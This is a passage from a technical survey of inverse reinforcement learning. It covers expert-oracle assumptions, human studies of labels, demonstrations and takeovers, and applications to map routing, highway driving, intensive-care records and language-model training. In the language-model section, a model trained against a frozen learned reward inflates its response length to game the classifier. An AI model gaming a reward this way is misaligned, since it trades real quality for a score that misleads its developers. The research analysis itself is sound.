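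Mediocre recordings can badly mislead a learner, as happened with CLARE, an earlier method that also fits a model of the environment. On the half-cheetah with one expert trajectory, CLARE never scored above 3% of the expert's total. Zeng and colleagues explain that it is trained to match the behaviour in all the data combined, so a million mediocre transitions outweigh a thousand expert ones.

The datasets differ in size and in the skill of the policies that generated them, as well as in coverage, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of coverage. The scores also measure the policy, not the reward. To test the reward, Zeng and colleagues used one learned from medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on the labeled data. It did about as well as a policy trained with the full method on medium-replay data. This shows that the reward carries over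 to another dataset from the same robot, but the laws of motion were the same in both datasets, so the result is not evidence that the reward would carry over to a new environment.

### Where a person might not behave like the program

In the tests by Villin and colleagues and by Bajgar and colleagues, the program that plays the expert follows the same formula, with the same value of η, that the learner uses to interpret the expert's behavior. These tests can therefore compare ways of querying the expert, but can't show whether the formula fits people.

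Using a program as the expert affects failures and successes differently. The rule that got stuck in the jail would also get stuck with a human expert, because it relies on the learner's own prediction, and the assumed formula predicts that all actions there are equally likely whatever the person does. A success depends more on the expert's answers. The unsolvable mazes are informative only if the expert chooses every move equally often when no goal is within reach. A person might instead stop, or keep trying the wall nearest the best goal, and the learner would then infer that the person likes the square where they stopped.

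Villin and colleagues show mathematically that if the expert is slightly wrong about the task, or more or less erratic than the learner assumes, the learned reward will have an error that no number of demonstrations can remove. When η is wrong, the bound on this error grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so it is four times as large for a 10% mismatch as for a 5% one. The analysis still assumes that one fixed reward explains what the expert does in every environment, which is not true of someone who tires or changes their mind after seeing a new maze.

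A program with a deterministic policy also always gives the same answer to the same question. Four Paths has 41 states and 20 steps, so AceIRL's 10,780 samples can include at most 820 different questions to the expert. At ten seconds per answer, a perfectly consistent person could answer them all in under two and a half hours. If the person's answers varied and the learner had to ask at every sample, the same run would take about 30 hours.

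Finally, a program does not have to be paid for its time. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the choice between whole trajectories and single answers depends largely on what each costs to collect. An experiment without people cannot measure those costs or show whether a person answers isolated questions less accurately.

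## Studies of how people answer when a learner chooses the question

A program that plays the expert answers from a single policy because someone wrote it that way. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do the same. To serve as an expert oracle, a person must understand any state the learner shows, know what to do there, give the action they would really take, and follow the same policy for every question. On the freeway ramp, a driver looking at a still picture might misjudge the speed of the car behind. The driver might never have met a lorry stranded across the lane, might claim to leave bigger gaps than they do, or might answer carelessly after two hundred pictures.

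### Pictures that nobody could label

An early attempt to use people as oracles did not meet the first two requirements. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe how Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, using an algorithm that chose images and asked people to classify them. The algorithm typically chose something like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the project failed.

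Such images help an algorithm locate the boundary between two digits, but people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a boundary lies. An IRL learner runs the same risk if it picks states without considering whether anyone has ever been in them.

Angluin and colleagues responded by studying learners that accept "I don't know" as an answer. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016), Zhu and co-authors analyse people who decline hard questions until they have seen enough examples to decide, and show that a learner can still learn from them if it asks extra questions.

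In IRL, a missing answer can do less harm than a wrong one. With RLP, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, missing feedback only keeps the estimated reward low. But if the driver wrongly names an action, RLP does not apply the penalty A to it, so its estimated reward may be too high and a planner may choose it.

### Labels on the robot's own path

DAgger, AceIRL and RLE all let the learner act and ask the expert which action to take in each state it reaches. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this kind of question on ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster.

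Each student first steered the robot through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The student then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. To label an attempt, the student watched a half-speed video and indicated with a mouse how the robot should have moved. Robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for robots trained partly on labels.

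Part of the difference may come from the states, because the robot's mistakes took it to places where it needed complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn. A follow-up with five of the students suggests that the labels also contributed. Each student steered the robot through five demonstrations and then tried to reproduce the same commands with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, so the labels accounted for about 5% of the variation in the in-and-out commands.

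These students had just handled the same states themselves, so they presumably knew what to do, but they still could not report their own actions accurately. The study directly tests whether people answer as they act, although the mouse may explain some of the error and five people is a very small sample.

### Drivers who misjudge their own driving

People may also be wrong about how they behave. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 people driving in a simulator. In a later session, they rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowledge, their own.

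On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, although the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. The correlation between how defensive they thought they were and how defensive they actually were was 0.40.

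Nobody in this study had to say what they would do in a particular state, so it is only indirect evidence about expert oracles. But it suggests that a driver who is asked "What would you do here?" may describe how they believe they drive, which can differ from how they actually drive. For a theorem about the expert policy, that difference is an error. IRL from recordings alone would give an autonomous car the driver's actual style. The driver's answer could be better evidence for the company designing the car, because it may be closer to how the person wants to be driven.

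### Whole trajectories from a chosen start

A learner can choose a starting state and have the person demonstrate the task from there, instead of asking for labels. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) compared two ways of choosing the starting state. The 26 participants used a joystick to make a simulated robot push a cube around an obstacle. For half of them, the learner began with starting states close to the goal and gradually moved further away. For the others, it chose starting states where its value estimates were most uncertain.

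The median participant failed 5 times with the easy-to-hard starts and 11 times with the uncertainty-based ones while producing ten successful demonstrations. The easy-to-hard group also finished in about 60% less time, including time spent waiting for the robot to train. But starts near the goal make the task shorter, so the study cannot separate the benefit of ordering questions sensibly from the benefit of asking easier ones. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because everybody struggled with the joystick.

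Participants in the easy-to-hard group also understood the requests better. Eight of the 13 noticed the progression, but only one of the 13 in the other group realised that the robot was asking where it lacked confidence.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied requests for whole trajectories in IRL itself. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. They knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and a laptop. The robot already had a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. It then asked for three more, either with no explanation, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the aim it was unsure about.

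The method rests on a model of uneven attention, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ ),

where φᵢ measures how the trajectory does on aim i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 2) but hardly attends to it (β = 0.1) therefore behaves like someone who attends fully (β = 1) but barely cares (θ = 0.2).

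The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the inferred reward. To measure quality, Merker and colleagues took the trajectories that the inferred reward favoured and calculated their true reward as a fraction of the possible range.

| Request | Average change in quality |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| After showing the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| After naming the neglected aim | +0.021 |

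The first two kinds of request made the reward slightly worse than if the robot had not asked. After watching the robot, people often misjudged which aim it had neglected.

The improvement in the last row came largely from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. Because the learner had named the aim, it assumed that people were attending to that aim and weighted the new demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the quality by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the results no longer differed significantly.

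Naming an aim also made people's performance on the other aims more variable, which suggests that they paid less attention to those aims. So the question changed the policy behind their answers, even though their goals stayed the same. A learner that pools all the answers as samples from one fixed policy would misread them.

### Taking over during a run

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person decide when to step in, because they doubted that people could give good labels without being in control. Drivers rely on feeling how the car responds. In ordinary DAgger, either the learner does all the driving and the person's commands have no effect, or control switches at random between the two from moment to moment, which can feel like a delay in the steering.

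In HG-DAgger, the person watches the learner drive, takes over when the car seems unsafe and hands back control after recovering. The learner trains only on what the person does while in control. On a simulated road with parked cars, this led to fewer collisions and road departures than DAgger or behavioural cloning with similar numbers of labels. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and by the fifth it was carrying out the person's command only about 44% of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the loss of control made the labels worse, but HG-DAgger also collects labels in different states, which could account for some of the improvement.

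Later evidence shows that takeovers have problems of their own. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. They scored each action using a reference policy trained on the true task reward. The robot's actions scored about the same just before a takeover as at other times, so the quality of the current action did not explain why people stepped in. People tended to intervene when

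V(state now) − V(state k steps ago) < a threshold,

where V is the value of a state under the reference policy. In other words, they took over when the robot had stopped making progress.

A learner that assumes each takeover is a response to the latest action would therefore often attribute it to the wrong action. The absence of a takeover does not necessarily mean approval either, because the person may still be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), using 3,585 corrections from 120 participants, likewise reports that people's first corrections came at all stages of a robot's movement.

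The actions people took after stepping in were also worse than those in ordinary human demonstrations. Some may simply have followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Yet *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows the best correction and performs it accurately, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

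### Cost and quality of the three requests

None of these experiments put all three kinds of request to the same people, so the comparison below combines different tasks and devices.

| Request | Cost to the person | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| An action for each state shown | Watching every run at half speed and marking movements (Laskey and colleagues) | Labels matched the person's own steering poorly |
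| A whole trajectory from a chosen start | 15 to 17 seconds each when guiding an arm by hand (Merker and colleagues); 5 to 11 failures for ten successes with a joystick (Hou and Eiben) | Depended on the start, and on whether the learner knew what the person was attending to |
| A takeover during a run | Watching the whole run and controlling about a fifth of it (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | Worse actions than in demonstrations, but safer driving than with DAgger's labels (Kelly and colleagues) |

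The students who labelled video saw each state in sequence. An isolated snapshot gives less context, so answers could be even worse. Asking for single answers looked efficient in simulation because a program answers as accurately as it acts. The evidence from people suggests that this advantage would shrink with human experts.

### Random slips and shared misconceptions

How much these errors weaken a guarantee depends on whether they are random. Suppose a driver would always brake in some state but doesn't always say so. The learner asks the same question repeatedly, gets independent answers, and takes the majority answer.

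| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 11 answers right | Majority of 101 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

In the first row, the driver knows the right answer and sometimes slips, so repeating the question helps. In the second, the driver is usually mistaken, perhaps believing that they would accelerate, so repeating the question makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues similarly distinguish independent errors from persistent ones, where the same question always gets the same answer. Repeating the question cannot correct a persistent error, but asking related questions sometimes can.

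Even random mistakes require a change to the theory, because the guarantees for feasible sets treat any action the expert names once as optimal. If 30% of answers are wrong, ten repeats of a question have a 97% chance of including at least one wrong answer, so the learner has to count how often the expert names each action instead. At that error rate, a standard bound shows that 124 repeats per question are enough to get all 1,000 combinations of state and step in the running example right with 95% probability. This would take about 344 hours at ten seconds per answer.

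Laskey and colleagues simulated random errors by randomly replacing labels with probability 0.3. Both ways of collecting data still reached the simulated expert's performance, but they needed more data. The low correlations in their study with people cannot show how much of the mismatch came from random errors of this kind.

With a systematic error, the theorem still holds for the policy behind the answers, which is no longer the policy the person follows. Let D be the distance between the feasible sets for these two policies. If the learner's estimate is within ε of the set for the answers, then

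distance(set for the behaviour, estimate) ≥ D − ε.

If the driver always brakes in a certain state but always answers "accelerate", and both actions lead to the same next state, D is at least 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner's estimate then has at least a 95% chance of being wrong by 0.9 or more. Further answers reduce ε but leave D unchanged, and the learner can't detect the problem from the answers.

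Asking more people helps only if their errors differ. In two of the four tasks that Basu and colleagues studied, several participants believed they drove more defensively than they did. Surveying a thousand drivers who shared that belief would make the estimate of their policy more precise but would not correct the error.

Reward compatibility, the graded measure of Lazzati and colleagues, gives rare states little weight, so the errors do limited damage when they are confined to those states. However, collecting more answers does not reduce that damage. If the driver enters such states on one in every hundred ten-step trips, the errors can change the expected total by up to 0.2, so the learner may be unable to reach a tolerance of 0.1.

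### How far better questions can help

One objection is that these studies used awkward questions and equipment. People might answer much more reliably if the learner asked for whole trajectories, started from realistic states and gave them better controls.

The evidence supports parts of this. HG-DAgger's results are consistent with the idea that people do better with uninterrupted control, and Hou and Eiben's results suggest that easier starts reduce failures. People also seem to find short segments natural. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 laypeople taught a program to drive round a track, and some demonstrated separate stretches because they could not reliably complete a lap. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) adds weak support from a single operator, who rated the workload of partial demonstrations at 46.7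 and of complete ones at 60.8. Either kind was enough to retrain the robot.

Better equipment involves trade-offs. The 12 students in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) preferred guiding a robot by hand for controlling it, but remote control for collecting data on a large scale. A more realistic interface also did not keep people's attention on every aim, since the participants who guided a real arm by hand still neglected some aims when the robot named another.

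A more basic drawback of realistic starting states is that they mostly produce answers about situations the recordings already cover. Starting on an ordinary stretch of ramp should produce better answers, but the learner most needs answers about states missing from the recordings, which are often states the person has rarely or never been in. This matters less under the looser definition of the feasible set, which ignores states the expert never enters. A learner that needs the stricter set still has to ask about such states, including the grass verge.

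A whole trajectory can ease the problem if the driver starts on the verge and soon returns to the road, because most of the later actions are then familiar. But the learner was missing the first few actions, and none of these studies measured whether people perform those as they would in real life.

Where researchers have recordings, they can check the answers by showing drivers states from their own trips, asking what they would do and comparing the answers with what they did. Laskey and colleagues did much the same with the robot arm. A poor match would be a reason to distrust the answers everywhere, but there is no recorded behaviour on the verge, so a good match would be weaker evidence about the answers there.

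## Applications to recorded human behaviour

Most applied projects cannot query the people whose behaviour they study, so recorded behaviour is their only evidence about the expert. Projects differ much more in how well they know the environment. Google has a map of the world's roads, for example, whereas no hospital has a complete simulator of its patients. Projects also differ in how they test an inferred reward when nobody knows the true one.

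### Route choice on a mapped road network

In Google Maps, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn onto the next segment. A given turn always leads to the same segment, so the map can serve as an environment oracle, and only the expert oracle is missing. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google researchers learned a reward for this network of about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips that people made using the app's navigation, and tested on 10 million trips from other dates. The average drive covered about 100 segments, so the training trips contain roughly 11 billion steps, or 55 per segment if people used all roads equally.

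For the researchers, a reward was more practical than a copied policy because the correct turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, and a policy would need a separate rule for each one. With a reward, they could store one number for each turn and use an ordinary route-finding program to find the route with the highest total.

One familiar ambiguity in the reward is also harmless in this use. Adding V(s) − V(s′) to the reward for going from segment s to segment s′ changes the total reward of every route between the same two points by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, even if a road later closes.

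The learning algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), starts from a hand-tuned reward and repeats these steps for the recorded trips.

1. Find the best route from each segment to the trip's destination under the current reward.
2. Predict the choices of a driver who follows the entropy model for the next H segments and takes the best route after that.
3. Raise the reward on roads that the driver's actual turns led to, and lower it on roads that the model predicted instead.

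With H = 10, RHIP gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the entropy model to the whole trip.

In the third step, the learner uses the map to work out how attractive the unused side road should have been, given where it leads. If the model predicts that drivers would take the road and none do, the learner lowers the road's reward. But if the hand-tuned reward already makes an unused road unattractive, the trips provide almost no evidence for changing that reward.

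The table shows how often the suggested route matched the driven route exactly. The hand-tuned penalties discourage such things as U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Method | Driving, worldwide | Driving, test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, linear reward | – | 45.5% | 49.4% |
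| RHIP, full reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The researchers report relative gains over the hand-tuned baseline of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, or about 7 and 11 percentage points. The two-wheeler figure does not cover the whole world. The average overlap between suggested and driven routes rose less, from 69% to 72% for driving worldwide.

The form of the reward mattered more than the choice of IRL algorithm. RHIP beat the next-best method by only about 0.2 percentage points. The full reward, which combines a neural network with a separate parameter for every connection in the road network, beat a linear reward by about 5 points for driving in the test cities.

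Those separate parameters also compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model gave that stretch a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map marked a stretch blocked by posts as drivable. Drivers went another way, so the model gave it a large negative reward. Both corrections improve the routes, but these rewards reflect errors in the model's transitions rather than drivers' preferences.

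The recorded trips are also imperfect evidence of what drivers want. People made them while the app was giving directions, so their choices presumably reflect its earlier advice to some extent. The trips also come from many people with different tastes, whereas the theorems assume one expert with one policy. The researchers trained a separate reward for each region, and these rewards predicted trips less well in other regions.

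### Ten drivers on a simulated highway

Lazzati and colleagues tested PIRLO, their pessimistic algorithm for estimating the inner and outer sets, on recordings from a 2021 study by Likmeta and co-authors in which ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway. The simulator could in principle have served as an environment oracle, but the test used only the recordings, as if neither the environment nor the expert could be queried. Each driver in turn served as the expert, and the recordings of all ten served as the behaviour data.

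PIRLO needs a finite list of states, so Lazzati and colleagues reduced the 25 recorded features to five. Four are yes-or-no: whether there is a vehicle to the left, to the right or in front, and whether the car is changing lanes. The fifth is the car's speed, in five bands. This gives 80 states, and the driver has three actions: turn left, turn right or continue.

They then wrote three kinds of reward by hand and used PIRLO to test whether each fitted each driver. The table gives the number of drivers for each verdict.

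| Hand-written reward | Certain to fit | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for whatever the driver did | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties for common driving faults | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The same penalties turned into rewards | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The results match the theory's "bitter lesson". The only reward that PIRLO accepted as certain describes behaviour, even though the pooled recordings also showed the outcomes of some alternatives. PIRLO never accepted the reward that describes a plausible motive, but it ruled out the opposite motive for everyone.

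The four rejections are harder to interpret because the check may have used the wrong sign for one part of the second reward. Lazzati and colleagues say this reward penalises changing lanes, having a car in front and having no free lane on the right, whereas the original study penalised drivers for staying out of the right lane when it was free. Using the opposite sign could explain the rejections, since the four drivers were among the five whom the original study described as keeping right, and PIRLO rejected the reward for none of the five who cared mainly about speed. But the reversal may be only a slip in the description, and Lazzati and colleagues note that their reward differs somewhat from the original one.

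The verdicts also have less theoretical support than PIRLO's guarantee suggests. The theory assumes a deterministic expert, but reducing the features merges situations that drivers treat differently, which makes their behaviour look more random. Lazzati and colleagues also removed some samples that did not meet the guarantee's conditions. If they had kept those samples, PIRLO would not have accepted even the first reward as certain to fit.

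The ten drivers recorded 500 runs of 400 steps each. The main term of IRLO's bound is about 15 trillion trajectories even for a loose tolerance of 10 on a scale that goes up to 800, and PIRLO's bound is higher. The theorem therefore gives no useful information about how close the estimated sets are to the ideal ones. The guarantee that the true feasible set lies between the two estimates does not depend on the amount of data, so a rejection could still be informative if the other assumptions held.

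### Hospital records that omit what the doctor saw

Hospital records usually come with neither a simulator nor an expert to query. Researchers cannot give a patient a drug just to see what happens, and the doctors have already made their decisions. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies the further problem that the record may leave out something the doctor knew.

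In their example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. The record omits blood pressure, so the learner finds doctors choosing both treatments in what looks like the same state. If it assumes strict optimality, it concludes that the two treatments are equally good. Under the entropy model with β = 1, it concludes that B is better by log 3 (about 1.1) and that doctors choose the worse treatment a quarter of the time. A planner that maximised this second reward would give B to everybody, including the patients who need A.

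More records of the same kind would not help, because they would show the same pattern. Querying an expert would not help either if the questions described only the recorded state, because a doctor could not answer without knowing the blood pressure, which is not recorded.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, first fits one reward r for all patients. It then freezes that reward and adds a correction for each patient n:

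r(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ(k, a).

Here x is the recorded state, a is the treatment, and κ is close to 1 when x is near a reference point μₖ and close to 0 when it is far away. The method looks for small corrections z that make the doctor's choices look nearly optimal. The average total size of these corrections measures the missing information. In navigation tests with simulated experts, hiding one yes-or-no fact gave a value of 1.2, and hiding two independent facts gave 2.7.

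They then applied the method to intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Each hour, the doctor could give a drug to raise blood pressure, fluids, both, or neither. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the doctor's.

| What the learner sees | Match with one shared reward | Match with corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
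| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Even with all the recorded information, one shared reward explained only 63% of the treatments. Adding corrections for each patient raised the match to about 90%, but the learner can fit up to 120 numbers to each patient's own treatments, one for each combination of 30 reference points and four actions. It reaches 90% even when it sees only the time. The 90% figure measures how well the model can explain past decisions. A new patient would have no corrections, so 63% is probably a better guide to what the shared reward can do. Benac and colleagues compare their result with the 50% to 60% that earlier methods achieved on this task, but the per-patient corrections give theirs a large advantage.

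The size of the corrections is more informative. It fell by more than half when the learner was given all the clinical variables, and hardly changed when the learner was given only those with little bearing on treatment. Even so, the size of the corrections doesn't prove that the record omits anything, because the method assumes that doctors are nearly optimal. If a doctor makes a mistake, or two doctors disagree, the method treats the difference as a sign of missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone who trusted the data more than the doctors could instead explain the corrections by doctors' mistakes or disagreements.

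The records are missing some observations. The learner also has no model of how patients respond, so it checks the consistency of rewards and values only along recorded steps and cannot tell what an untried treatment would have done.

### Demonstrations for language models

For language models, the environment presents less difficulty than the expert. When a model writes a single response, the result of adding a token (a word or part of a word) is always known, as in the arithmetic test of Kim and colleagues. In a longer conversation, the next state also depends on the user's reply, which no simple rule predicts. The evidence about the expert is usually a fixed set of demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to learn from.

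Developers normally use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of behavioural cloning that makes the demonstrated tokens more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives two arguments for using IRL instead. One is that cloning's losses can grow with the square of the horizon. However, Foster and colleagues showed that this growth comes from learning a separate policy for each step, whereas a language model uses the same parameters throughout. The other is that a model with a recovered reward can pursue the expert's goals in states that are absent from the demonstrations. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer rewards from experts' written reasoning for a similar reason, which is that fine-tuned models can be fragile once they stray from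 the demonstrated text.

SFT and IRL differ less than these arguments suggest. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL, so a fine-tuned model already contains an implicit reward for each token. This fits the result that maximum likelihood and the min-max loss agree when nothing in the environment is random. Any advantage of IRL over SFT must then come from how developers use or restrict the reward. Li and colleagues extract the token rewards and use them to train the fine-tuned models further, which consistently improves their performance on instruction-following tests.

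*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward that depends only on eight features of the whole response: its length, five measures of its topic, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from responses by the model being trained, and a response gets a higher reward the more it resembles a demonstration. The classifier keeps learning from the model's newest responses as training continues.

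Despite the paper's title, other language models wrote the demonstrations, mostly GPT-5.1. The researchers could have asked GPT-5.1 for more, so an expert oracle was available. They trained small open models, Qwen and Gemma. The table shows how often each trained model's response beat the original model's on new prompts, ignoring ties, as judged by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, second dataset, 4,000 demonstrations |
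|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| Learned reward | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |

Training on the learned reward after SFT beat SFT alone in every column. The learned reward alone lost to SFT in the first column and clearly won in the last, so neither is always the better starting point. For Gemma, the simpler approach of training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after SFT did better than either, winning 75.9% of comparisons. On Qwen with 4,000 demonstrations, the same approach won 73.8%, which was worse than SFT.

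### Testing a reward where people did not go

Wiliński and colleagues also show how a learned reward can fail once a model trains on it. In one experiment, they fitted the classifier once and then froze it. The classifier had learned to associate length with demonstrations, so the model earned more reward by writing more. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier ranked the model's responses above held-out demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons, but the model won only 58.1% of comparisons with the original, compared with 79.0% for SFT.

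When the classifier kept learning, responses stayed near 650 tokens and the model won 85.8% of comparisons. This remedy requires simulating the environment, because learning depends on samples of the model's behaviour under the current reward. A policy learned from hospital records could drift towards unusual treatments unnoticed, because nobody can safely try it out.

Researchers usually test an inferred reward by checking whether it predicts what people did in a held-out part of the record, but this test cannot detect such failures. Suppose a reward overrates by 1 an action that drivers take on one trip in 1,000. This adds only 0.001 to the average error over held-out trips, but a policy trained on the reward may choose that action on every trip, which raises the average error to 1. The concentrability coefficient measures this kind of ratio, here 1,000. If no driver ever takes the action,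 the error does not appear in the held-out trips, however many there are.

This matters less if the goal is only to predict what similar people will do in the same conditions, because the test covers those conditions.

A good policy can also score badly on held-out data. About half of the routes that RHIP suggested differed from what people drove, but some of those drivers might have been just as happy with the suggestion. To find out, Google has to show people the routes. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reports "intuitive wins" for users in live A/B experiments, which give the new system to some users and the old one to others, but gives no figures.

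| Record | Main test | Check outside the record |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps trips | Exact match with trips from other dates | Live experiments with users, no figures given |
| Highway recordings | Whether PIRLO's verdicts were plausible | None for PIRLO; the original study trained policies in the simulator on its own inferred rewards |
| Intensive-care stays | Match with doctors' treatments | None |
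| Language-model demonstrations | Comparisons of responses to new prompts | New responses, with a language model as judge |

The language-model test evaluates the trained policy's behaviour, which held-out prediction cannot do. But Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour a particular style or length, and no people took part in the comparisons.

A live experiment tests the routes directly, but the learned reward only indirectly. A driver in Spokane gets the same improved route whether the negative reward on the blocked stretch reflects a real dislike or a mistake in the map. The difference would matter if the city removed the posts, because routes based on the learned reward would still avoid the stretch.
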